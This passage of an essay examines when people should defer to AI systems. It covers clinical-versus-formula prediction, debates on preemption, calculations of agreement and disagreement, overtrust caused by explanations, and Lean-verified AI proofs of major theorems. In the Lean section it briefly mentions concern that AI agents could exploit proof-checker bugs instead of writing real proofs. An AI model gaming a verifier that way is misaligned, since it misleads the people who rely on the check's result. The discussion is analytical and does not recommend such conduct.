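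Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, which is a weaker claim than that AI is an expert. They add that AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Changes in scientific instruments make this more believable. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes a shift from instruments that apply a fixed rule from physics to instruments that learn from data how to turn their inputs into a measurement. Because the maker of a mercury thermometer can explain how it works, they can also predict that it will stop working when the mercury freezes. The limits of a learned instrument usually have to be found by testing it, much as a hospital tests a new doctor. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) similarly reports that in research generally,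 it is becoming harder to distinguish a tool from a collaborator or a discoverer.

It may be more useful to look at how people use an answer than at what produced it. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. For example, a doctor might use a program to help diagnose pneumonia. If she has read the trial of the program and uses its error rates to work out how likely pneumonia is given the answer, she is using the program as an instrument. If she believes the answer simply because the program gave it, she is treating the program as an authority. She might use the same program both ways at different times. Which she should do depends on how much weight an authority's answer deserves, which is a separate dispute.

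Bell wants to address such questions without first deciding what AI is. In philosophy, testimony means telling people things, and most definitions require that the speaker intend to communicate. That seems to rule machines out, so some philosophers have proposed new terms. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020) discusses "quasi-testimony" by machines, and Ori Freiman later defined "AI-testimony" as output that people experience much as they experience human testimony but that no human had a direct part in producing. Bell thinks that such definitions do little to help us decide when to believe a machine, and that they can also misclassify cases. He imagines a student who has several models write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the one she likes best. Her professor detects the fraud but learns something about Soviet media from the essay. This seems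 a good example of learning from AI, but Freiman's definition may exclude it because the student chose the essay.

Bell instead proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. He adapts three conditions from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. First, the machine and the imagined person must resemble each other in observable ways, such as having a track record. Second, those features must be what makes the conclusion true in the person's case. Third, no known difference between the two should break that connection in the machine's case.

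A layperson may have to choose between two AI systems that disagree about her symptoms. For choosing between two human experts, Goldman recommended looking at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. Bell argues that these criteria apply to machines too, because they show who is likely to be right. Agreement is harder to interpret than the other two. If nine models out of ten agree, they may have learned from much the same text and picked up the same mistake. But Bell's method allows him to adjust the imagined person he compares with the machine. To think about a medical program with a flat manner, he suggests picturing a nurse who shows no emotion. For models that agree, one could picture ten doctors who all learned medicine from one textbook, whose agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

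Bell's main example is an argument by Amber Ross about opaque AI. Ross starts from the philosopher John Hardwig's minimal conditions for deferring to an expert whose reasoning one can't follow: the layperson has not done the reasoning, could not do it, and could not assess the evidence for herself. Ross adapts these to machines by requiring that no person or transparent program has done the task on the same scale, that no transparent program could practically do it, and that there is no time to explain the opaque one. Bell objects to a cruder version of the first condition, which would drop the reference to scale, because it would let people rely on a machine for something they could easily check. A person who meets Hardwig's conditions needs to rely on someone else, but a quack's patients meet them too, so evidence of reliability has to come from elsewhere.

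Bell concedes that his method helps less directly with questions about how a model's construction affects its credibility, such as what kind of training it needs before its answers justify belief. Those may well be the most important questions, because nobody would think to compare the models to ten doctors with one textbook without knowing something about where the models got their data.

### Authority over answers and over standards

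People who work in a field answer its questions and decide which questions are worth asking, which methods to accept and what counts as a good answer. A machine can take over answering the questions while people keep making those decisions.

A professional Go player sits on a committee that sets tournament rules. A Go program plays far better than she does, and when they disagree about an ordinary position she is almost certainly wrong, so she is no longer the authority on moves. The committee now has to decide how many points to give the player who moves second, to make up for the disadvantage. The program can estimate which number gives both sides an equal chance by playing itself thousands of times. But the committee also has to decide whether to allow draws, and whether the chances should be equal for programs or for people, who make different mistakes. Those decisions depend on what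 kind of game the players want, so a stronger program would improve the estimate but not settle them.

The committee's position is unusually secure because the rules of Go are conventions. In science, many standards can be better or worse at getting to the truth, and a machine might learn which ones are better. A system could be better than any statistician at designing drug trials, or better than any mathematician at picking fruitful conjectures. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends giving authority to whichever component of a partnership has earned it, and there is no reason to apply this to answers but not to standards.

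A system earns authority through its record, but that record only counts for people who already accept the standard used to judge it. Suppose a program picks conjectures that lead to more new theorems than the ones mathematicians pick. It has earned authority over which questions to ask if mathematicians want as many theorems as possible, but perhaps not if they mainly want to understand why things are true. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* takes the second view for science as a whole, describing its aim as a durable understanding shared by people. A patient waiting for a drug might reasonably care more about whether it works. A program's success at producing theorems or drugs doesn't settle which aim science should have.

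Keeping a say over standards also takes some skill at the work itself. If the members of the Go committee no longer played well enough, they could still vote on a new rule, but they would not understand how it would change the game.

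## How far to defer to a system that is usually right

A doctor can accept that a diagnostic system is more accurate than she is and still be unsure what to do when it contradicts her. She might adopt its answer outright, weigh it against her own reading of the scan, or follow it unless she has information that the system lacks. Psychologists began collecting evidence on this choice almost a century ago, when the systems were sums that a clerk could do on paper.

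### Clinicians and formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess reported on 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. To predict who would succeed on parole, he took 21 facts about each offender, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists predicted the same outcomes by their own judgment. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believe this was the first comparison of its kind.

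In one study that Meehl reviewed in 1954, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after interviewing each student and reading test results, an eight-page personal record and another interviewer's notes. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, analysed 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In an earlier summary of this work, Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies that clearly favoured the formula, 64 that were roughly even and 8 that clearly favoured the clinicians. A clear win meant a gap about as large as the difference between getting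 50% and 60% of predictions right. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a type of problem on which people do better. Experienced clinicians did not do noticeably better against the formulas than beginners.

The even results overstate the clinicians' skill, because the clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. But the formulas often relied on people to supply the facts. One formula used psychiatrists' own ratings of patients with schizophrenia to predict how they would respond to electroshock therapy, and it predicted far better than the psychiatrists did. The studies therefore show that people are poor at combining facts into a prediction, but not that they are poor at noticing the facts.

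*50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (Bishop and Trout, 2002) concludes that experts should almost never override a predictive formula. Experts who were shown the formula's answer and allowed to change it predicted less accurately than the formula alone. Bishop and Trout blame overconfidence. In one experiment on causes of death, people who put the odds that they were right at 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time. Experts are slow to notice their overconfidence because they seldom get systematic feedback. For example, an admissions officer who trusts her interviews never learns how the same decisions would have turned out without them.

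### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when to override a formula. An equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Nobody would stick with that estimate after learning that he broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast.

Grove and Meehl take this exception seriously because, although each such fact is too rare to be worth including in a formula, there are many of them, and together they may affect a sizable group of people. But few of the facts that make experts want to override a formula are as clear as a cast. Anyone can see a cast, and everyone agrees about what it prevents. A parole board member who senses that a prisoner has changed may be wrong about the change, and also about whether people who change in this way stay out of prison.

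Grove and Meehl also argue that clinicians are not usually right when they disagree with a formula. The two are equally accurate where they give the same yes-or-no prediction, so clinicians would be more accurate overall if they were usually right in the remaining cases. The studies show that clinicians are not more accurate overall.

This argument counts all disagreements together, and most of them may not involve broken legs. Clinicians also depart from the formula because they weigh the same facts less accurately, or differently from one day to the next. Suppose a formula is right in 800 cases out of 1,000. A clinician overrides it in ten cases because of something as plain as a cast, and she is right each time, which brings the total to 810. She also overrides it on a hunch in 90 ordinary cases, in 72 of which the formula was right. Those overrides gain 18 correct answers and lose 72,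 so she finishes with 756. Counted together, her overrides look like a mistake, although she was right to override the formula in the ten plain cases.

It is therefore hard to say how often real broken legs occur. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated them from hunches, and they advised clinicians to set a high threshold for overriding. The experiments that Bishop and Trout cite show that overrides do more harm than good overall, though a few may still be worth making. Some medical facts are nearly as decisive as a broken leg. A doctor who knows that her patient had part of a lung surgically removed last year has good reason to doubt a program that is given only today's scan and reports something abnormal there. If the system is a general language model, she can also type in the missing fact and ask again, which Meehl's formulas did not allow.

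### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Philosophers have had much the same dispute about human experts. Linda Zagzebski holds that once I recognise an authority, I should stop weighing the authority's belief against my own reasons. On her view, called preemption, the authority's belief that p gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", as Jäger quotes her. I may remember my own reasons, but my belief should no longer rest on them. Anne Baril, who reviewed Zagzebski's book on the subject, notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation systems as authorities, so the view applies to machines with little adjustment.

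Zagzebski took the idea from Joseph Raz, who had used it to explain political authority. A driver who accepts a speed limit drives at or below it rather than averaging it with her own estimate of a safe speed. Zagzebski's main argument for treating beliefs the same way, also from Raz, is about track records. If an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do and I always adopt its judgment, then in Raz's words "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". If I follow it only when it seems right to me, I let some of my own mistakes back in, as the experts did when they overrode the formula.

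The argument gives a good reason to adopt the authority's answers, but it doesn't establish how confident to be in each one. Wright (2016) argues in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* that authority over beliefs differs too much from political authority for Raz's argument to carry over. One relevant difference is that the driver has to pick a single speed, and can obey the limit while thinking it too low, whereas belief comes in degrees. A doctor can therefore accept the system's diagnosis and still be less sure of it than before she looked at the scan herself.

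On the total-evidence view, a layperson should treat the authority's answer as a weighty reason and add it to the reasons she already has. Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Jäger all defend versions of this view. Lackey thinks preemption, in which the authority's answer replaces the layperson's own reasons, is never right. Dormandy and Jäger allow it in some circumstances, for example when a layperson has no idea of the answer and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

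Jäger tells a story about the philosopher Bocheński, who had to plan a long flight as a trainee pilot. After careful calculation, he chose an altitude of 9,500 feet and a route through points A and B. His instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet through C and D, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed him. Jäger argues that the instructor had probably not considered Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good ones. Following the instructor still seems sensible, since he had flown the route and Bocheński had not. But if Bocheński had just heard of a storm between C and D, he would have been foolish to ignore it because an authority had told him to fly that way.

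Dormandy's argument concerns cases in which my own reasons support what an authority believes. Let a be the fact that an authority believes p, and let r be a reason of my own for believing p. She argues that p is more probable given both than given a alone, so that Pr(p | a and r) > Pr(p | a). This holds only if r adds information not already contained in a. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend a limited version of preemption, think that it usually doesn't. In their view, learning what an authority believes typically gives a layperson reason to think that the authority has already evaluated the layperson's evidence, and done so better, so using that evidence again would count it twice.

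A second reading of the same evidence can still be useful, because two people can look at the same scan and make different mistakes. One might miss a shadow when tired, and the other might catch it. The second reading would be worthless only if the first had already found everything the scan could show.

Preemption also rules out rejecting an answer merely because it sounds outrageous, as Grundmann (2021) concedes in *Preemptive Authority*. He replies that some outrageous expert judgments are true, and that laypeople can reject others on better grounds, such as a logical mistake or disagreement from other experts. This seems right, and it is especially relevant to systems that surpass people, because some of their best answers will be ones no expert expected.

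Jäger raises a different objection in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). He argues that good teachers want pupils to see where their own reasons go wrong, rather than replace those reasons with the teacher's say-so. But a pupil can accept that the teacher's answer is correct and still examine her own reasoning to learn from it. The objection therefore works better against forgetting one's reasons than against deferring about the answer.

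### What agreement and disagreement are worth

A small calculation shows how much the two views differ. Suppose that an AI system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and a doctor 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. Both are right in 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of cases, and both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. They agree in the remaining total of 77% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 0.76 ÷ 0.77, or about 98.7%, of the time.

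They disagree in the other 23%. The system alone is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of all cases, and the doctor alone in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. So when they disagree, the system is right with probability 0.19 ÷ 0.23, or 0.826, which is odds of 4.75 to 1. To overrule it, the doctor needs further independent evidence that favours her answer by more than 4.75 to 1. A colleague who is also right 80% of the time and sides with her supplies only 4 to 1. But suppose she thinks the patient has the disease, the system says not, and a laboratory test comes back positive. If the test is positive for 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, the result supplies 8 to 1, which is enough. (All this treats yes and no as equally likely at the start. With a rare disease, a yes from either of them would deserve less confidence.)

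A strict preemptionist adopts the system's answer with 95% confidence whether or not the doctor agrees. Someone who uses the total evidence adopts the same answer, but with 98.7% confidence when the doctor agrees and 82.6% when the doctor disagrees. The 95% is the average of these two figures, weighted by how often each case occurs, so the preemptionist's confidence is right on average but too low when the doctor agrees and too high when the doctor disagrees. Suppose a surgeon operates only when she is at least 90% sure, and her own diagnosis contradicts the system's. She would go ahead if she used the preemptionist's figure, but would order another test first if she used the total evidence.

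Preemption is easier to defend as a rule for people who would be bad at weighing their own judgement against the system's. The calculation uses the doctor's measured accuracy, but at the bedside she goes by how sure she feels. The system is right 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. Someone who feels 100-to-1 certain will think that this justifies overruling it, yet in the experiment that Bishop and Trout describe, people who felt that certain were right only about 2.7 times for every time they were wrong. Even people who set the odds at 10,000 to 1 or higher were right at most 90% of the time, which is 9 to 1. None of them should have overruled a system with this record just because they felt certain.

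Errors are rarely fully independent. A blurred scan is hard for everyone, and a program trained on radiologists' labels may have learned their mistakes. The next table keeps the two accuracies at 95% and 80% and varies only how often the system and the doctor are wrong about the same case.

| Cases that both get wrong | Answer right when they agree | System right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
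| 0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1% (independent errors) | 98.7% | 82.6% |
| 3% | 96.3% | 89.5% |
| 5% | 94.1% | 100% |

The more mistakes the doctor and the system share, the weaker their agreement is as evidence, and the more likely the system is to be right when they disagree. In the last row, the doctor makes all of the system's mistakes plus others of her own, so she is never right when they disagree. Even in the first row, where they never err together, the system is right in four out of five disagreements. On a yes-or-no question, the more accurate party is right in most disagreements however the errors are related, which generalises Grove and Meehl's point about clinicians. A doctor who wants to overrule the system therefore needs a reason specific to the patient, beyond her general competence.

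The calculation also assumes that the doctor reached her judgment independently of the system. If she looks at the system's answer first and then agrees, her agreement may be very weak evidence that the answer is right. She can avoid this by writing down her reading before she sees the answer.

### When to withhold deference from AI

Lange thinks AI makes preemption both more attractive and more dangerous. It is more attractive because some systems in narrow domains don't tire, give reproducible answers and can improve much faster than a person. But he argues that three familiar objections to preemption are each stronger when the authority is a machine.

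One risk of relying on a system that is usually right is uncritical deference. No authority has thought of everything, and a user may have a good reason that it has not considered. She can often tell when a human expert has missed her reason, but when a system is opaque and has an excellent record, she is more likely to assume that it has already taken her reason into account.

The second objection, from Lackey, is entrenchment. Someone raised among white supremacists or terrorists will pick authorities who share their views, and preemption then gives her no way to correct those views. Jäger answers that such people aren't authorities on his definition, since they are not better placed to reach the truth, though he admits that this doesn't help those who trust them. Lange adds that algorithms also shape what people see, often without their noticing. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic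 Agency*, gives the example of Claire, who grew up with racist beliefs and now learns that they have no scientific basis. If AI keeps offering her statistics on skin colour and success in her society, she may take a correlation as support for her old view. This is a real danger with a feed or search engine that selects what she reads, but it matters less for a program that reads chest scans.

The third objection is that preemption cuts people off from the proper basis of their beliefs. A doctor who sets aside her medical reasoning for a bare verdict has no reasons left to examine. Lange says that AI systems show no hesitation and offer no accessible reasoning. That description fits the image programs of a few years ago better than the language models of 2026, which express doubt and give reasons, although neither reliably shows how the model reached its answer.

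Lange proposes that users defer to a qualified system by default but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees with it.
- The user has an independent reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

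He calls this a total-evidence view, but the user usually just accepts the answer, so it works much like preemption with exceptions. The doctor in the calculation is not comparably reliable, and if she has only looked at the same scan as the system, she has no new reason either. None of the four conditions applies to her disagreement, even though her disagreement should lower her confidence from 95% to 83%.

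The harder question is whether she can tell when a condition holds. She can recognise the first if she knows which patients the developers tested the system on, because she can see that the child in front of her is six. The boundary is much less clear with a general language model, because nobody has listed the medical questions on which it is reliable.

The second condition is nearly impossible for one person to check. Suppose the system's accuracy has slipped from 95% to 90% since the hospital changed its scanner. Over 20 patients she should now expect two errors instead of one, but she has a 39% chance of seeing one or none, even if she eventually learns every patient's true diagnosis. A hospital that compares thousands of answers with later diagnoses would notice the drop. Grove and Meehl recommended much the same for formulas in 1996. They pointed out that a trainee or a supervised clerk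 could count the hits and misses, and that a few hundred cases would be informative.

A conflict between authorities is easy to notice, but the user also has to know that the second source is about as reliable as the first. The last condition is Meehl's broken leg again, where the user knows a fact that the system lacks and that should change its answer. People think they have such a fact far more often than they do. The best safeguard is probably the one Lange mentions, which is to give the system the new fact and see whether its answer changes. This works only if the system responds to the fact itself and not to the user's insistence.

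Lange's objections are in some tension with his remedy. If AI systems' failures are as hard to see as he says, users will often miss the signs that they should not defer. He partly accepts this, since he requires continuing checks on a system's reliability and a way for users to detect trouble, and he concludes that few current systems qualify. He thinks narrow medical imaging programs come closest. Much of the decision about when to defer then falls to the hospital or the regulator, which can keep records that a single doctor cannot.

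### How people defer in practice

The older experiments mostly found that experts deferred too little, but several recent ones found that people deferred too much, especially when a system explained its answers. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work to criticise the display of chains of thought, the step-by-step text a language model generates before its final answer. Users often see only a summary of this text, or a label such as "analysing", and even the full chain does not always reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

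In one study that Lack and colleagues describe, many participants failed to notice when two explanations of an AI system's output conflicted. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some assumed that "the model must know something I don't". In another study, adding citations to a model's answers raised people's trust even when the citations were random. Researchers have also found that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad, and that some explanations make people more likely to follow wrong advice.

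The effect varies between people. Xu and colleagues gave laypeople and primary care physicians AI advice on skin conditions, with explanations in several formats. The explanations made laypeople more likely to accept the advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting it when it was wrong. Cheatle and Banks (2026) found that handing part of a task to AI can also leave people's confidence mismatched with their accuracy. Some become too sure of wrong answers and others too unsure of right ones, and both groups will misjudge when to overrule the AI.

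To tell whether people defer too much to a system, researchers have to count both how often people accept its wrong advice and how often they reject its correct advice. Suppose a system answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Someone who always follows it accepts all five errors and scores 95. Someone who rejects 20 of its answers at random will, on average, catch one error and reject 19 correct answers, for a score of 77. A researcher who counted only how often people accept wrong advice would rate the second person as more careful, even though she gets 18 more questions wrong on average.

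By that standard, an explanation is useful if it leads people to reject wrong answers more often than right ones. Lack and colleagues know of no evidence that explanations do this, and they want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. They say a visible chain of reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. They argue that it makes the system look like it thinks, and that people defer to it if they also believe it thinks better than they do.

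Their advice seems too strong for people who can check the reasons they are given. If a model mentions a shadow on the scan, a radiologist can look for it, whether or not the model relied on it. A patient can't check for the shadow, and may well become more confident in the answer without learning anything about whether it is right.

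## How to treat a result that no person understands

A radiologist can look for the shadow that a program mentions, but some results give people nothing comparable to look for. In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about a day after its release, although nobody had read it. Biologists use the protein shapes that AlphaFold predicts without being able to follow how it arrives at them. Anyone who asks whether to "accept" such a result is really asking four questions:

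- Is it true?
- Does it say what we think it says?
- Why is it true?
- What can we do with it?

We can often answer some questions about a result and not others. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, so they knew that it worked and what to use it for, but not why it worked. OpenAI's September proof about fluids was correct, but people who thought it covered fluids with no outside force misunderstood what it proved.

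### Opacity and reliability

*The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definition of opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know, at that time, every element of it that is relevant to whether she should believe the result. It is essentially opaque to her if human limits make it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys was thinking of simulations such as weather models, which perform more steps in a second than anyone could check in a lifetime. The definition fits neural networks even better, because an engineer can print out the billions of numbers inside one and still not know which of them matter to a particular answer.

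Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) replied in *Grounds for Trust* that people can be justified in believing the result of an opaque process if they have good evidence that the process is reliable. They list four sources of this evidence: tests of whether the program works as designed and matches measurements, checks that its results survive small changes in the assumptions, its record in earlier uses, and the judgment of experts. None of these requires anyone to follow the process step by step. The idea comes from Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

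A track record is good evidence that a result is true, provided that it covers results of the same kind. A program that reads chest scans has a record on thousands of similar scans. But there is only one Riemann hypothesis, and Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. If mathematicians had had only the AI model's record, they would have been right to doubt the new proof. They believed it because a computer had also checked the formal proof, and such checking is reliable whatever the theorem and whoever found the proof.

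Durán and Formanek's reply does not explain why a result is true. A perfectly reliable source that answered only "yes" or "no" would justify many beliefs without explaining why any of them is true.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians first argued about this fifty years ago. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries never share a colour. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. They showed that this map would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and that whichever one it contained, it could be turned into a smaller map that also needed five colours, contradicting the assumption that it was the smallest. People can follow this outline, but a computer spent over a thousand hours checking the individual arrangements, and nobody could go through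 all of its work by hand.

Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* that mathematicians who accepted Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what they meant by "proof". Until then a proof had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through it and see that each step followed. The term goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who meant that people must be able to recognise and reproduce a proof, not that it must be short or easy, as Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. Appel and Haken's readers relied instead on a machine having run and given a certain output, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics now included experiment.

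Tymoczko imagined a community of Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, proves many theorems in the usual way. Simon then starts to announce results whose proofs are too long to print, saying that he has checked them himself, and the other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form. The difference is that we have good evidence that computers work, though it comes from physics and engineering rather than mathematics.

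Paul Teller (1980) replied in *Computer Proof* that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, Appel and Haken changed the method of checking without changing the concept of proof. This seems right, but it leaves in place the experimental element that Tymoczko noticed and suggests that checking proofs always involved it. A referee who works through a 200-page proof relies on her memory and attention, whose reliability we also know only from experience, and usually on theorems she has never checked.

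In practice, mathematicians settled the matter by adopting new habits for computer-assisted proofs. According to Klowden and Tao, they learned to publish code that others could run, to confine the computation to a few clearly stated lemmas, and to supply extra data for testing the computation. Klowden and Tao say that this moved the standards of proof towards those of the natural sciences, which is close to what Tymoczko had claimed.

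### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant such as Lean makes the checking far more systematic, because its core, a small program called the kernel, tests every step against fixed rules of logic. Translating a proof into formal language used to be very slow. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, the journal's referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all of it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that he and his collaborators then spent about 20 person-years formalising it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

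OpenAI's proof about fluids, announced the same month, also came with a Lean version. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the work, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (quoted in *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). In November he and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Riemann proof, posted a proof that fluids can break down even without an outside force. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes this as the stronger result.

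The Riemann proof tested the method much harder, because there was no other evidence that the proof was correct. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that on 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 files containing 17,374,215 lines of Lean. Reading the archive at one line per second, without sleeping, would take 201 days. The note did not contain the proof, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it.

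The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement certifying the proof. They worked through four checks that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out eight days before the proof appeared.

1. The formal statement has to say what mathematicians mean by the theorem. A statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory and in Lean had examined it.
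2. The code has to compile, which means that the computer can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people compiled the archive on their own machines and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The theorem at the end of the archive has to be the one in the statement, since 17 million lines leave plenty of room to redefine a word along the way. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and drew only on Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that it matched the theorem proved.
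4. Every step has to be valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. They worked on an inert copy, so that no malicious code in the archive could interfere.

The last check needs more than one program because kernels can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless asked to. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

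Suppose five checkers each have a 1% chance of accepting a faulty proof, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five accept it is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But if there is also a 1% chance that the formal statement is wrong, adding checkers does not reduce that chance, because they all test the same statement. This is why the first check, of the formal statement itself, matters most and is people's responsibility.

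Buzzard gives an example of a theorem stated wrongly in Lean in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Typing this into Lean in the obvious way produces a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, but an AI system could easily disprove it, and every checker would accept the disproof. A person who knew some mathematics and some Lean would spot the mistake in seconds.

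The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its definitions were already in Mathlib. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another prize problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, according to the Xena post. The company Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the system proved the theorem, presumably because a wrongly defined group would make the theorem false.

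Buzzard found that about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release had code that neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have been misled. Even the Riemann proof has to be described carefully. Alpöge also proved the "generalised" Riemann hypothesis, but as Maier points out, he did so only for one family of functions, and mathematicians often use the name for a much broader claim.

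### From a verified proof to an explanation

By 21 November, mathematicians knew the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis and that it was true, but they did not know why. Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", a remark McBurnett (2026) repeats in *After the heroes*.

Alpöge's note gives a hint, which Maier summarises. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a similar statement about curves in a simpler number system. One method, due to Stepanov, builds a polynomial that vanishes many times over at each point being counted. A polynomial can vanish only so often, which limits the number of points. With ordinary whole numbers, "vanishing many times over" has no obvious meaning. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate this repeated vanishing with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. A specialist could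 start from this hint, but it falls far short of an explanation.

Progress since then has been quick. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had said a prose version ran past 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke and gave 60,000. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half of one percent of the original length, that passed all the same kinds of check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses in traditional language but does not prove them. On 2 December *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that still lacks one essential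 estimate. The proof was opaque to everyone in November, but nothing so far suggests that it is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense.

The Jacobian conjecture was a different case. It concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The conjecture was that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone as a whole. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. A mathematician can verify it by hand. The first step is to calculate that a certain determinant is a nonzero constant, which shows that the map can be undone near every point. The second is to find two points that the map sends to the same place. So nobody had to trust a machine about whether the counterexample was correct or what it showed. It was much harder to see where it had come from, and Terence Tao took up that question in a blog post he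 called a "digestion" of the example.

Weinreich (2026), whose *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* opposes all use of AI in mathematics, gives Tao's explanation little credit because Tao disclosed that it reported thoughts an AI model had generated for him. Weinreich compares this to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The novice may win a game, but only as a messenger. The comparison would be fair if Tao had copied out something he couldn't follow. One can tell a messenger from someone who understands by asking a question the original message did not cover, such as what happens to the example if one term changes. The novice would have to go back to the grandmaster, while a mathematician who had learned the idea from an AI model could work out the answer herself. It would then make little difference who had first explained the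 idea to her.

### Must someone be able to explain a proof?

Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. He would call even a computer-verified proof "incomplete" if nobody could explain it properly.

The rule draws on the mathematician William Thurston's 1994 paper *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Thurston held that mathematicians succeed by helping people understand and think more clearly about mathematics, not by meeting a quota of theorems. In his opinion, few people had really doubted Appel and Haken's result on the four-colour theorem, and the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

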